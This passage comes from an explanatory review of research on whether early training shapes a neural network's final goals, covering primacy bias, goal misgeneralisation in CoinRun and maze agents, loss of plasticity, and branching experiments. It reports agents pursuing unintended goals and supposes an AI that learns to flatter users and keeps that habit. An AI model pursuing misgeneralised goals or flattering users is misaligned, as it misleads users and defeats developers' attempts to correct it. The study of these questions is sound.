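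Bu and colleagues could often predict this early in training. They stopped a run when its estimates or loss exploded, which happened in 31 of 64 runs with a two-legged walking robot and 11 of 32 with a four-legged one, although the runs for each robot differed only in their random seed. They then looked back at how fast the estimates had grown by step 15,000 of 80,000. For a random pair of runs, this growth correctly predicted which would fail first about 78% of the time for the two-legged robot and 98% for the four-legged one. The share of dormant units predicted failure no better than chance.

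These were stress tests, with very wide networks and none of the usual normalisation. In ordinary networks, value estimates did not diverge on the walking task even at 16 updates per step. Resets also helped the cheetah agents, whose estimates never diverged, so divergence can't explain every benefit of resetting. The evidence now favours value divergence as the cause of the most severe failures at high replay ratios, though overfitting and inherited features may still explain some of the milder ones.

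The term "primacy bias" has also spread to language models, where it has a different meaning. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) treat all of pretraining as the "first experience" and ask how it limits later reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they used small image networks so that they could control both stages. They pretrained the networks on handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then rewarded them for correct answers. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the networks took to learn the rare digits and the fewer weights changed along the way.

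The networks eventually learned the rare digits when the rewards were concentrated on them, but then began to forget the common ones. So the early training slowed new learning without protecting what the networks already knew. Here too, resistance to new learning is a separate effect from retention, and Nguyen and colleagues use "primacy bias" to mean only the resistance.

### What the agents kept

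None of the work on replay ratios shows an agent holding on to an early goal. The reward stayed the same throughout training, so nothing the agents learned early could turn into a goal that later rewards opposed. The four-legged robot in the priming experiment failed to learn to run, but it did not pursue a goal learned from its first 100 data points. A critic with runaway estimates overestimates the value of actions in general, and there is no sign that it favors those that earned reward first.

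SPR's network for estimating future reward has five layers, and Nikishin and colleagues got their best results by resetting only the last one, which turns features into an estimate for each action. The features the agent had learned early were evidently worth keeping, and much of the harm lay in how the agent used them.

If the agent in Turner's story resembles SPR, the attachment between its actions and the diamond concept may be easier to replace than the concept itself. But ordinary training did not fix SPR's last layer, even though a better one would have earned more reward, and someone had to reset it. Finding out how long a bad attachment would last without such intervention requires an agent that has clearly learned a goal.

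### Goal misgeneralisation

Some agents seem to learn goals, and sometimes the wrong ones. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its developers intended. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

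Unlike the failures at high replay ratios, this one leaves the agent's skills intact. The agent still jumps over obstacles and dodges enemies, but it heads to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to move right rather than to seek the coin.

More varied training reduces the problem. The more often Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agent ignored it. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins throughout a level, including in places where they had never seen one.

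*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions may not correct a wrong goal. Suppose the coin is at the end of 999 levels out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end then earns at least 99.9% of the possible reward, so training that maximises average reward puts almost no pressure on it to change. The paper proves that such training can produce the wrong goal if the situations that distinguish it from the right one are rare enough.

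It also proves that a different objective, minimising the largest regret in any level, avoids the problem. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. The agent's regret is largest in the one exceptional level, so training has to deal with that level. In experiments, methods based on this idea misgeneralised less often, but still did so sometimes.

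This is relevant to Turner's disagreement with Chan about an early disposition that earns reward in 99 tasks out of 100. Chan expects the disposition to disappear, which is more plausible if training emphasises the remaining task. The disposition could last a long time if training only maximises average reward across tasks.

However, these experiments do not show that early goals last. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward throughout training, so the agent's preference may have come from which goal was easier to learn rather than which it learned first. Where the coin's position varied, it did so from the start of training. To test durability, one would train an agent until it reliably ran right, then start moving the coin, and compare it with an agent trained with varied coin positions from the start.

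In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Turner, Peli Grietzer and others studied the internals of a similar agent, a simulated mouse that had always found its cheese near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

The researchers identified 11 channels, or groups of units, that seemed to track the cheese. They could make the mouse head for a square of their choice by editing these channels. Editing one channel scored 0.647 on average on a measure of how likely the mouse was to take the path to that square, and editing all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the real cheese there worked better, so other parts of the network must also have helped the mouse seek cheese.

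Shard theorists see this as support for their picture of competing goals that depend on context, and it is, at least for one small network. But the study examined an agent whose training was over and did not change the reward to see which goals would survive, so it cannot show whether the order in which the goals formed mattered.

### Changing the reward

A few studies have switched an agent's reward partway through training, mostly to measure how fast it adapts. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018), agents learned to find a reward in one corner, and the experimenters then moved it to the opposite corner. The agents were slow to find it there because their old behaviour steered them away. An ordinary agent was just as slow every time the reward moved.

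Other agents in that study had extra hidden variables behind each weight, some of which changed slowly. After the first switch, these agents adapted much faster. The slow variables still stored where the reward used to be, so the agents could return to the old behaviour when it was rewarded again. An early goal can thus survive in a network without controlling its behaviour, much as a weakly active shard can in shard theory.

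*Reward Inflation* (2026) trained a simulated cheetah to run forwards for a million steps and then rewarded it for running backwards. The agents recovered. A technique meant to preserve plasticity sped up the early recovery, but agents with and without it performed similarly later. Running backwards directly conflicts with running forwards, so the agents gave up a long-rewarded behaviour once the reward opposed it. But the experiment measured performance, so it would not have revealed a remaining preference for going forwards in some other situation.

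*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. Agents moved through small mazes towards an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. They received a reward of 1 for reaching it and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents learned one goal each. Brown and Young then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy on a second goal, which gave 96 agents trained in two stages of three million steps each.

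Afterwards they placed every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects that included colours and shapes the agents had never seen. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent. The choices were surprisingly orderly, and the scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in about 90% of the remaining pairs where it had a clear one.

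Agents still favoured the first goal's colour and shape after the second stage, even when the second goal had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. In such cases, reversing the two stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. In a stripped-down version, an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and training raises both equally until the goal object's value reaches a fixed total, say 2. Training an agent on a red cross brings red to 1 and cross to 1. If the agent then trains on a red ring, that object already has a value of 1 because it is red. Training adds only 1 more, so red rises to 1.5 and ring to 0.5, while cross stays at 1.

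The agent now values the red cross at 2.5 and the red ring at 2. When both are present, it chooses the cross with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 62%, even though it trained on the ring more recently. An agent that learned the goals in the opposite order would prefer the ring by the same margin. If the second goal had been a black ring, which shares neither color nor shape with the red cross, the agent would value both goals at 2.

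Turner's "job security" idea predicts this sort of result. Pursuing red already earns part of the reward, so the agent has less to gain from learning to pursue the ring. The preference for red is also a disposition and not just a skill, since it governs which object an agent chooses when it could reach either.

Order seems to matter less than these examples suggest, though. Brown and Young compared several versions of their full model, which allows some features to have more influence than others. They scored each version's predictions by their distance from the agents' actual choices, so that lower is better:

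| Version of the model | All agents | Two-stage agents, predicted from one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Ignores everything but the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Guesses at random | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Leaving out the first stage makes the predictions much worse, but ignoring which stage came first makes little difference, especially in the first column. What the agents had trained on mattered much more than when they had trained on it. Shapes generally influenced the agents more than colours. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. A developer who taught an early preference for something inconspicuous might find little trace of it later.

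The experiment is also limited as evidence on durable values, because the second-stage mazes for these 96 agents contained only the new goal. An agent that still preferred red crosses lost no reward, because it never encountered one. The preference survived in situations that later training did not cover, as the old patterns did in Kleinman and colleagues' matrix completion task. A harder test would put the old goal in every second-stage maze, so that going to it wastes steps and reduces the agent's reward, and measure how long the preference lasts.

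Each agent also had only one random seed, so a difference between any two agents could be due to chance, though the large number of combinations partly makes up for this. Brown and Young used one learning algorithm and one type of network, and they acknowledge that much longer training might weaken both the early preferences and the effect of conspicuous features.

Shard theory makes a bolder prediction, that an early value can sometimes persist even when abandoning it would earn more reward. Grietzer has proposed an experiment to test this. An agent first learns to jump high for reward, and then gets power-ups that raise or lower its jumps. After the agent has some experience with these, the experimenter introduces green potions that lower its jumps but multiply its reward. Without a potion it might jump 10 units and earn 10, and with one it might jump 6 units and earn 18.

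Grietzer tentatively predicts that the agent will try the potions and then avoid them. A single drink strengthens the drinking habit only a little, but it may immediately teach the agent that potions weaken its jumps. Its established shard for jumping high would then steer it away from the next potion before the habit could grow. For this to work, the agent would have to predict the consequences of its actions, but it would not have to understand its own training. Grietzer also allows that the habit might grow too strong before the agent learns to avoid potions.

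Nobody appears to have published this experiment. It would need a control, because an agent that avoids potions after one or two drinks may not have learned how much reward they give. The experimenter could make the agent drink several thousand potions and then let it choose freely. A second agent, which had potions available from the beginning, would show whether the network can learn to drink them. If the second agent drank them and the first still refused, early training would have given the first agent a preference that it kept even though drinking would bring more reward.

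## Long training that reduces the ability to learn

An agent that still refused the potions after long training might have a lasting preference for high jumps, or it might no longer be able to learn anything. Networks do sometimes lose the ability to learn. A network trained on hundreds or thousands of tasks in a row can end up learning new tasks no better than a far simpler network.

### Thousands of image tasks

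Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, built a long series of tasks from ImageNet. In each task, a network learned to distinguish two classes of object, such as cats and houses. It trained for 250 passes through 1,200 small photographs, was tested on 200 new ones, and then moved on to the next pair. The 1,000 classes allow about half a million pairs, and later pairs are no harder than earlier ones, so a lasting fall in accuracy means the network has become worse at learning.

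The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy had fallen close to or below that of a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixel values. The researchers cleared the last layer before each task, so the decline must have come from the layers below it.

In a second test, a ResNet-18 learned to recognise five classes of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, while continuing to train on the old classes. Up to 40 classes, it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. The network had lost plasticity without favouring the classes it learned first. Dohare and colleagues found no correlation between when a class was added and how accurately the network recognised it, even though the first five classes had been in the training data for 4,000 epochs and the last five for 200.

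Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing the units that the network uses least. It gives each unit a running score,

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 |h| Σ|w|

where h is the unit's current output and the sum adds up the sizes of its outgoing weights. From time to time, the program gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb the network's output at first. In the test with 100 classes, this happened about once every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units.

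Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity. On the 5,000th pair of ImageNet classes, a network trained with it reached its best accuracy in ten epochs, while a fresh network needed about 125. Ordinary weight decay also kept networks improving for at least 5,000 pairs, as did Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks the weights and adds a little random noise to them. Loss of plasticity is therefore a common but avoidable result of standard training.

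### A walking robot and a cycle of video games

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that developers also use to train language models on human feedback. When they changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, the robot walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. With constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every attempt. Researchers usually stop such experiments at about 3 million steps, before this collapse would show.

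*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent called Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, on five Atari games in a fixed cycle. Rainbow played each game for 20 million frames before moving to the next, and kept its weights throughout. The researchers compared it with a hypothetical agent that forgot everything between games but always learned as well as a fresh one. Rainbow eventually did worse than this agent. Each time it returned to a game, it learned more slowly and usually finished with a lower score, and in some games it eventually stopped improving at all.

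Abbas and colleagues examined an agent that cycled through games, returning repeatedly to *Alien*. On its tenth visit, its weights changed only 20% as much as on its first, although its errors had grown. The weights of an agent that played only *Alien* for the same number of frames still changed 75% as much as they had at first. In the cycling agent's upper layers, very few units still produced any output. The lower layers, which process the picture, stayed active but received little gradient from the upper layers.

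The size of the change between tasks mattered too. When the agent cycled through different versions of a single game, it clearly lost plasticity in *Breakout* but not in *Freeway*, where it recovered faster on later visits and beat its earlier scores. The longest runs took 50 days, so each setting had only five. Abbas and colleagues present them only as evidence that the failure can happen.

### Inactive units, large weights and narrow features

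Abbas and colleagues' agent used ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. A unit that outputs zero on every example receives no gradient, so training can't reactivate it unless changes in earlier layers alter its inputs. Sokar and colleagues (2023) extended this idea to dormant units, whose average activity is far below their layer's average. To test whether inactivity was the problem, Abbas and colleagues replaced each unit with a pair, one receiving the input x and the other −x, so that one of the two is almost always active. The agent then learned each game at least as well as it had on its first visit.

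But inactive units explain only part of the loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues combined weight decay with a method from Sokar and colleagues that resets dormant units, and the combination did worse on the walking robot than weight decay alone. *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that networks often lose plasticity without any units getting stuck.

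Weights also tend to grow during long training, which can slow learning. This effect is easiest to see in a network with layer normalisation, which rescales the inputs to a layer's units to a fixed average and spread. If all the weights feeding into the normalisation double, the output stays the same but the gradient halves, so a gradient step changes the weights' direction only a quarter as much. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) studies this fall in the effective learning rate. In Dohare and colleagues' experiments, weight decay stopped the growth and reduced the loss of plasticity, but it did not prevent that loss in one long series of tasks with handwritten digits.

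Another suspect is a collapse in the variety of a network's features. Dohare and colleagues measured this variety by effective rank,

exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of the features' total strength that lies in the k-th independent direction. If four directions are equally strong, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% of the strength and three have 1% each, it is about 1.2. In the digit tasks, effective rank fell as networks lost plasticity. Yet Shrink and Perturb almost eliminated the loss while leaving the network with a lower effective rank than ordinary training did, so a low rank can't be sufficient to stop a network learning.

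### Curvature and the optimiser

To compare these explanations, Lyle and colleagues needed a measure of plasticity that did not depend on any particular task. They trained a copy of the network for 2,000 steps on a random target function and recorded the remaining loss. A network's plasticity is then

P(θ) = b − E[loss after training from θ]

where θ is the network's weights, b is a fixed baseline, and the average is over many random targets. They tested the size of the weights, the variety of features and the number of dead units as explanations, and none could account for all the losses of plasticity.

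Lyle and colleagues found the curvature of the loss landscape a more promising explanation. Where the loss curves sharply, a step of ordinary size overshoots. They compared a network trained by gradient descent with one whose weights moved at random in steps of the same length. Gradient descent produced more curvature and more conflict between the gradients of different examples. This suggests that training itself makes networks harder to train, beyond the effect of moving the weights away from a well-chosen starting point.

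The optimiser can do damage more directly. Adam, the most common one, divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. By default, the first average covers roughly the last ten steps and the second roughly the last 1,000. Suppose a network has memorised its training labels, so its gradients are close to zero. The task then changes, and the gradients jump to a new constant level. Twelve steps later, the first average has reached 72% of its new level, but the second has reached only 1.2%, which makes its square root 11% of its new value. The update is therefore about 6.6 times its normal size.

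When Lyle and colleagues randomised the labels that one of their networks had memorised, updates like these disabled most of its units. In this example, the update never exceeds its normal size if both averages decay at the same rate. Dohare and colleagues matched the two rates for the walking robot, which then performed much better, although its performance still declined.

### Changing targets

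In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied which kinds of task reduce a network's ability to learn. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels and repeatedly replaced between 1% and 100% of the labels at a time, keeping the total number of replacements the same in each case. Replacing every label at once did the most harm, while replacing 1% at a time hardly interfered with learning.

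Lyle and colleagues also found that a network can lose plasticity even when its task does not change. A reinforcement learning agent's estimates of future reward tend to rise as it improves, so its training targets become large. The researchers imitated this by training a network to predict random numbers with the same constant added to each. The larger the constant, the worse the network later learned new targets. One direction in the network's features seems to have represented the constant and dominated the others.

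Several independent faults can each reduce plasticity, so fixing one may leave the others. Layer normalisation and weight decay together almost eliminated the loss in several artificial tasks, whereas Dohare and colleagues found that a different kind of normalisation made networks learn better at first but worse later. The difference may be due to the effective learning rate, which shrinks as weights grow. Normalisation lets weights grow without affecting the output, and weight decay limits that growth. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that methods acting throughout training, as weight decay does, worked better than occasional interventions.

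### Why gradient descent does not repair the damage

*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why later training fails to undo the damage. It proves that gradient descent can't leave certain sets of weights once it has entered them. In one such set, units are stuck where their response is flat. In another, two units have the same incoming and outgoing weights. They give the same output and receive the same gradient, so they stay identical whatever the data, and the network has in effect lost a unit. Adam doesn't help, because it treats identical gradients identically.

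Random changes can separate duplicates. Joudaki and colleagues deliberately created duplicates in simple networks, and adding noise of 1% of the gradient's size at a single step was enough to start separating them. An image transformer also escaped the trap but did not move far from it. This fits Dohare and colleagues' conclusion that lasting plasticity requires a source of randomness besides gradient descent.

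But noise does not always help. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) describes earlier work in which the noise from training on small batches drew networks towards such traps. Dropout, which switches off random units at each step, freed Joudaki and colleagues' simple networks but increased the loss of plasticity in Dohare and colleagues' digit tasks. A method that frees a network from an artificial trap may therefore not prevent ordinary networks from becoming trapped.

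### Language models learning Vietnamese

Most of these networks were small, and their tasks changed far more often than anything does in the training of a language model. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested transformers with between 5 million and 314 million parameters (weights), not counting those that represent individual tokens. The models trained on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, and then started again with English. The longest runs went through 48 cycles.

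After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese. They scored the copy by the area under its loss curve, so a lower score means faster learning. They reset the optimiser before each new language, so leftover averages of old gradients can't explain the results.

At first, training on the other languages usually helped. The 53-million-parameter model's score improved by 0.5% from its level after the first cycle, and the largest model's by more than 1.5%. Later the scores of all the models began to get worse. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues took each model's turning point as the onset of plasticity loss and fitted a power law to the results:

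T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before onset and P is the number of parameters. The last column of the table shows the result of applying this law to each model.

| Parameters | Observed onset (tasks) | Tokens before onset | Onset given by the law (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion | 19 |
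| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion | 138 |

Doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8, so the delay grows slightly more slowly than model size. The law is based on only eight models. A straight line fitted them almost as well, but was worse at predicting a model left out of the fit.

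These effects are very small. In a separate comparison, 27-million-parameter models that had trained on Japanese scored 2% worse on Vietnamese than models that had trained on English. That difference, from changing one earlier language, is larger than the entire benefit the largest model reportedly gained before its turning point. Such differences between languages often hid the loss of plasticity, so the researchers looked for its onset only in results that followed languages with similar effects on Vietnamese, and smoothed those results.

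The onset is the point at which more training begins to hurt the model's ability to learn Vietnamese, not the point at which the model becomes a poor learner. The 27-million-parameter model reached its onset after about 80 billion tokens, but its score became worse than after the first cycle only at 320 billion.

Language models do not normally train on one language at a time, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages. These models eventually lost plasticity too, so abrupt changes in the training data are not necessary for the loss, though they may speed it up. The 27-million-parameter model's score became worse than on its first test after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when it trained on one language at a time.

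None of the usual explanations for plasticity loss accounted for the results. In the 106-million-parameter model, the weights shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles while the model's ability to learn Vietnamese got worse. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model became dormant, but the 12-million-parameter model, one of the worst affected, had no increase in dormant units after its fifth cycle.

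### Overtrained language models

When extrapolated to a model with a billion parameters, the law predicts the onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compare this with the results of *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025), which studied models pretrained on an unchanging mixture of data. Billion-parameter models did worse after fine-tuning if they had been pretrained on more than 2 trillion tokens. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no consistent decline after 2 trillion, and the law predicts none before about 9 trillion. The match is encouraging, but the 7-billion-parameter models are 22 times the size of the largest model used to fit the law.

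Worse results after fine-tuning can have two causes. The weights may resist change, so the model doesn't learn enough of the new material, or they may have become fragile, so learning the new material damages abilities the model already had. Resistance would tend to preserve an early disposition, while fragility would make it easier to destroy by accident. A lower final score is compatible with either, so it isn't evidence that long pretraining protects early values.

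### Resetting where a model looks

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, claims to have located the damage in small language models. The experiments concern induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared before. If a text contains "Marlow Finch" and "Marlow" appears again, a model with this ability predicts "Finch". It depends on two attention heads in different layers. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use.)

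Dong trained a 70-million-parameter model on plain text and added passages full of repetition at different points in training. When the repetitive passages came at the start, induction appeared after about 500 steps. When they came after 600 or 1,200 steps of plain text, it took about 1,100. After 3,600 steps of plain text, it did not appear within another 4,400. Meanwhile, the model's loss on held-out text had fallen smoothly from 5.46 to 1.63, so a developer watching only the loss would have seen nothing wrong.

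Dong then reset different parts of the attention heads. A head's query and key weights determine which tokens it attends to, and its value weights determine what information it takes from them. Resetting the query and key weights restored the ability to learn induction in all six runs, while resetting the value and output weights restored it in none, the same as no reset. Dong concludes that the heads had become fixed in patterns useful for plain text, leaving too few available to learn a new skill.

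The contrast between six successes and none is convincing for this model and this skill. But Dong tested the late learners only on induction, not on unrelated material, so the result may reflect a conflict between two uses of the same attention heads rather than a general loss of plasticity. When repeated passages made up more than about 70% of the training mix, the model could usually learn induction again without a reset, though Dong tried this only a few times. Larger models also kept the ability to learn induction for longer. A 410-million-parameter model could still learn it after 8,000 steps of plain text, while the limit for the 70-million-parameter model was about 3,200 steps.

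If Dong is right, the heads became fixed in where they attend rather than in what information they carry. Similarly, the agent SPR improved most when researchers reset only the layer that used its features. An early disposition might persist in the same way, as a habit of responding to certain cues. But the model in Dong's experiment became unable to learn a new skill, which doesn't show that an old behaviour would survive training against it.

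### Whether lost plasticity protects early values

Loss of plasticity does not depend on whether the network has learned good or bad behavior. Lyle and colleagues measured it with random targets, and the traps Joudaki and colleagues describe hold for any data. Suppose an AI system learns early in training both to be honest and to flatter its users, and then loses most of its plasticity. That loss would make both behaviors hard to remove with later training. A developer who noticed the flattery late would be better off with a system that could still learn.

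Plasticity loss also comes too late to support shard theory. A network that stops learning keeps, at best, the dispositions it has at that moment. If training replaced an early disposition before then, losing plasticity would protect the replacement. In Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' experiments, even the smallest models trained on 30 billion tokens before the decline began, which leaves a long time for early dispositions to change.

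Networks that stop learning do not reliably keep what they know. Abbas and colleagues' agent spent 80 million frames on other games between visits to the same one. When that game came back, the agent showed no sign of remembering it and was worse at learning it again. Dohare and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their walking robot on the unchanging floor. The robot had once walked well, so it must have forgotten how, and because it could not relearn, it must also have lost plasticity.

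Remedies for plasticity loss don't also prevent forgetting. With paired units, Abbas and colleagues' agent regained its ability to learn, but it still had to relearn each game on every visit. Continual backpropagation does not address forgetting either. Joudaki and colleagues note that a network's performance on old tasks can stay intact while its ability to learn new ones declines. However, losing plasticity does not protect a network from forgetting.

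A network that is too rigid to learn new skills may still forget old ones, because learning a skill takes many coordinated changes to the weights, while a few harmful changes can ruin it. A single oversized step from Adam can both disrupt an old behaviour and disable units that the network needs for a new one.

Dormant units could in principle preserve early learning. If a ReLU unit outputs zero on all the current data, the gradients for its incoming and outgoing weights are zero, so without weight decay these weights do not change. If an old situation later activated the unit, it could send the same signal as before. A disposition might survive long training this way if the training never activated it and the surrounding layers did not change too much. But the Atari agents showed no such benefit when they returned to old games.

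One of Dong's experiments suggests that a learned behaviour depends more on continued use. Dong trained small transformers until they had learned a task, then reduced the task's share of the data. When the task still made up 2% of the data, all eight networks kept the ability for 30,000 steps. At 0.1%, only two did. When Dong removed the task entirely, performance fell to chance within 200 steps. This supports the part of Turner's diamond story in which every later task ends with a diamond, and suggests that even occasional rewards might be enough to maintain the disposition. It doesn't support the idea that a disposition lasts merely because it formed early.

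For most current systems, loss of plasticity probably matters little. Dohare and colleagues expect it to have only a small effect when a network trains on one large dataset and is then fine-tuned on a few smaller ones, because the damage builds up over many tasks. Both the loss and its remedies could matter more for an AI system that kept learning throughout its use. One remedy, continual backpropagation, scores each unit by its activity over roughly the last 100 updates. A unit that mattered only in rare emergencies would score low, and the method might replace it. Developers who used the method to keep a system teachable could therefore erase a good disposition because the system had not needed it recently.

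## Experiments that reorder, branch or switch the training data

Loss of plasticity usually builds up over many tasks, but a single early stage of training can change the final network even when nothing is wrong with that stage's data and the task stays the same. Experimenters test for this by varying the early training and keeping the later training the same.

### Training on half the data first

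Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, asked whether a company that receives new data every day can keep training yesterday's network instead of starting again, a practice known as warm starting. They trained a ResNet-18 on a random half of a set of CIFAR-10 photographs until it fitted them, and then on the whole set. A second network trained on the whole set from the start. Both fitted the training photographs equally well, but the warm-started network classified only 51.7% of new photographs correctly, against 56.2% for the other. With Adam instead of plain gradient descent, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. (All of these are low for CIFAR-10, partly because the experiments used a small, constant learning rate and no data augmentation.)

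Both halves of the training data came from the same source, unlike in the blur experiments, where the early photographs were faulty. Even a few epochs on the first half did some harm. When photographs arrived 1,000 at a time and the network continued from its previous weights after each delivery, it fell steadily further behind networks trained from scratch. Logistic regression, a single-layer model whose loss has only one minimum, was barely affected.

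In the second stage, the unfamiliar photographs produced much larger gradients than the familiar ones, which the network already classified with confidence. Ash and Adams's remedy was Shrink and Perturb, the method that later kept Dohare and colleagues' networks improving over thousands of tasks. Before each new stage, it changes every weight θ to

θ ← λθ + noise

where λ is between 0 and 1. In a simple ReLU network with L layers, this multiplies the output by λ^L, apart from the noise. The network still gives the same answers but is less sure of them. With three layers and λ = 0.6, the outputs shrink to 0.216 of their size. If there are two classes and the network favours the right one by a margin of 5, the margin falls to 1.08, and the gradient from that photograph rises from 0.007 to 0.25. Networks treated with λ = 0.6 matched the accuracy of networks trained from scratch and took less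 time to train.

Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because neither shrinking only the last layer nor penalising confident answers during training solved the problem. Some warm-started networks did catch up without Shrink and Perturb when Ash and Adams used larger learning rates or smaller batches. But these networks took about as long to train as a fresh one, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so they seem to have recovered by losing what they learned in the first stage.

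The warm-started network trained for longer and saw the first half of the photographs more often, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of order. It also measured accuracy, so it cannot show whether the first stage left the network with a different disposition.

### High and low path dependence

If path dependence is high, features that form early survive, and later features build on them. A developer could examine a half-trained AI system, identify its goals, and expect the finished system to have much the same goals. But two companies using nearly the same training recipe might end up with systems that have different values.

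If path dependence is low, separate training runs produce similar models, and better features that form late replace the early ones. Developers could predict the result from the data and the network's design without tracking each training step. But they would learn little about the finished system from an early check, and early lessons would fade.

These descriptions combine two questions that may have different answers. One is how well a half-trained network predicts the finished one, and the other is how well one finished network predicts another trained in almost the same way.

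### When the outcome becomes fixed

A branching experiment can address both questions. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained an image network for k steps and made two copies. They finished training the copies on the same photographs, but in different random orders and with different random crops and reflections. Then they tested the networks that lie on a straight line between the copies' final weights, W₁ and W₂. If E(W) is the error of a network with weights W, the barrier between the copies is

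max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

where α runs from 0 to 1. If both copies have an error of 8% and the worst network on the line has an error of 9%, the barrier is one percentage point. Frankle and colleagues count anything under two points as no barrier. In that case the copies lie in the same valley of the loss landscape, a condition known as linear mode connectivity.

When Frankle and colleagues branched the networks at the very start, the copies of all but the smallest network ended up in different valleys, and networks near the middle of the line between them did no better than guessing. The barrier disappeared when the copies separated later, after 1.5% and 3% of training for two networks trained on CIFAR-10 and after 20% for a larger network trained on ImageNet. Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart, so they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with a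 full course of training after each split and got the same results.

*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) found that a network's final valley was settled within the first two to three epochs of a 200-epoch run, even with a constant learning rate. It also measured the distance between two copies' answers by dividing the number of test photographs on which they disagreed by the number expected if they made their mistakes independently. For two networks with 10% error on ten classes, independent mistakes would produce disagreement on about 19% of photographs, so actual disagreement on 9.5% gives a distance of 0.5. Copies that separated later ended a smaller distance apart, but even copies in the same valley gave noticeably different answers.

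The valley limits where a network can end up, but the networks still had a lot to learn after it was determined. Partway through training, Fort and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation, which can't develop new features, and trained that instead. The approximation matched a fully trained network only if they made the switch after 30 to 90 epochs.

In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two identical networks on the same batches in the same order, but changed one network's weights by an amount of size 10⁻⁷ at a chosen step. In one type of network, when they made the change before about step 2,500, the two copies often finished in different valleys of the loss landscape and gave different answers for many photographs. Later changes had much less effect. After that point, the network's features kept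 changing, but only within a narrow range of directions.

Two networks can behave identically even if there is a barrier between them. For example, a network that computes w₂w₁x might need the product of its two weights to be 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the right answer for every input, but halfway between them, at (0, 0), the output is always zero. Similarly, swapping two units in a larger network along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. Fort and colleagues' comparison of networks' answers, and a similar one by Zhou and colleagues, are therefore better evidence of different behavior than the barriers are.

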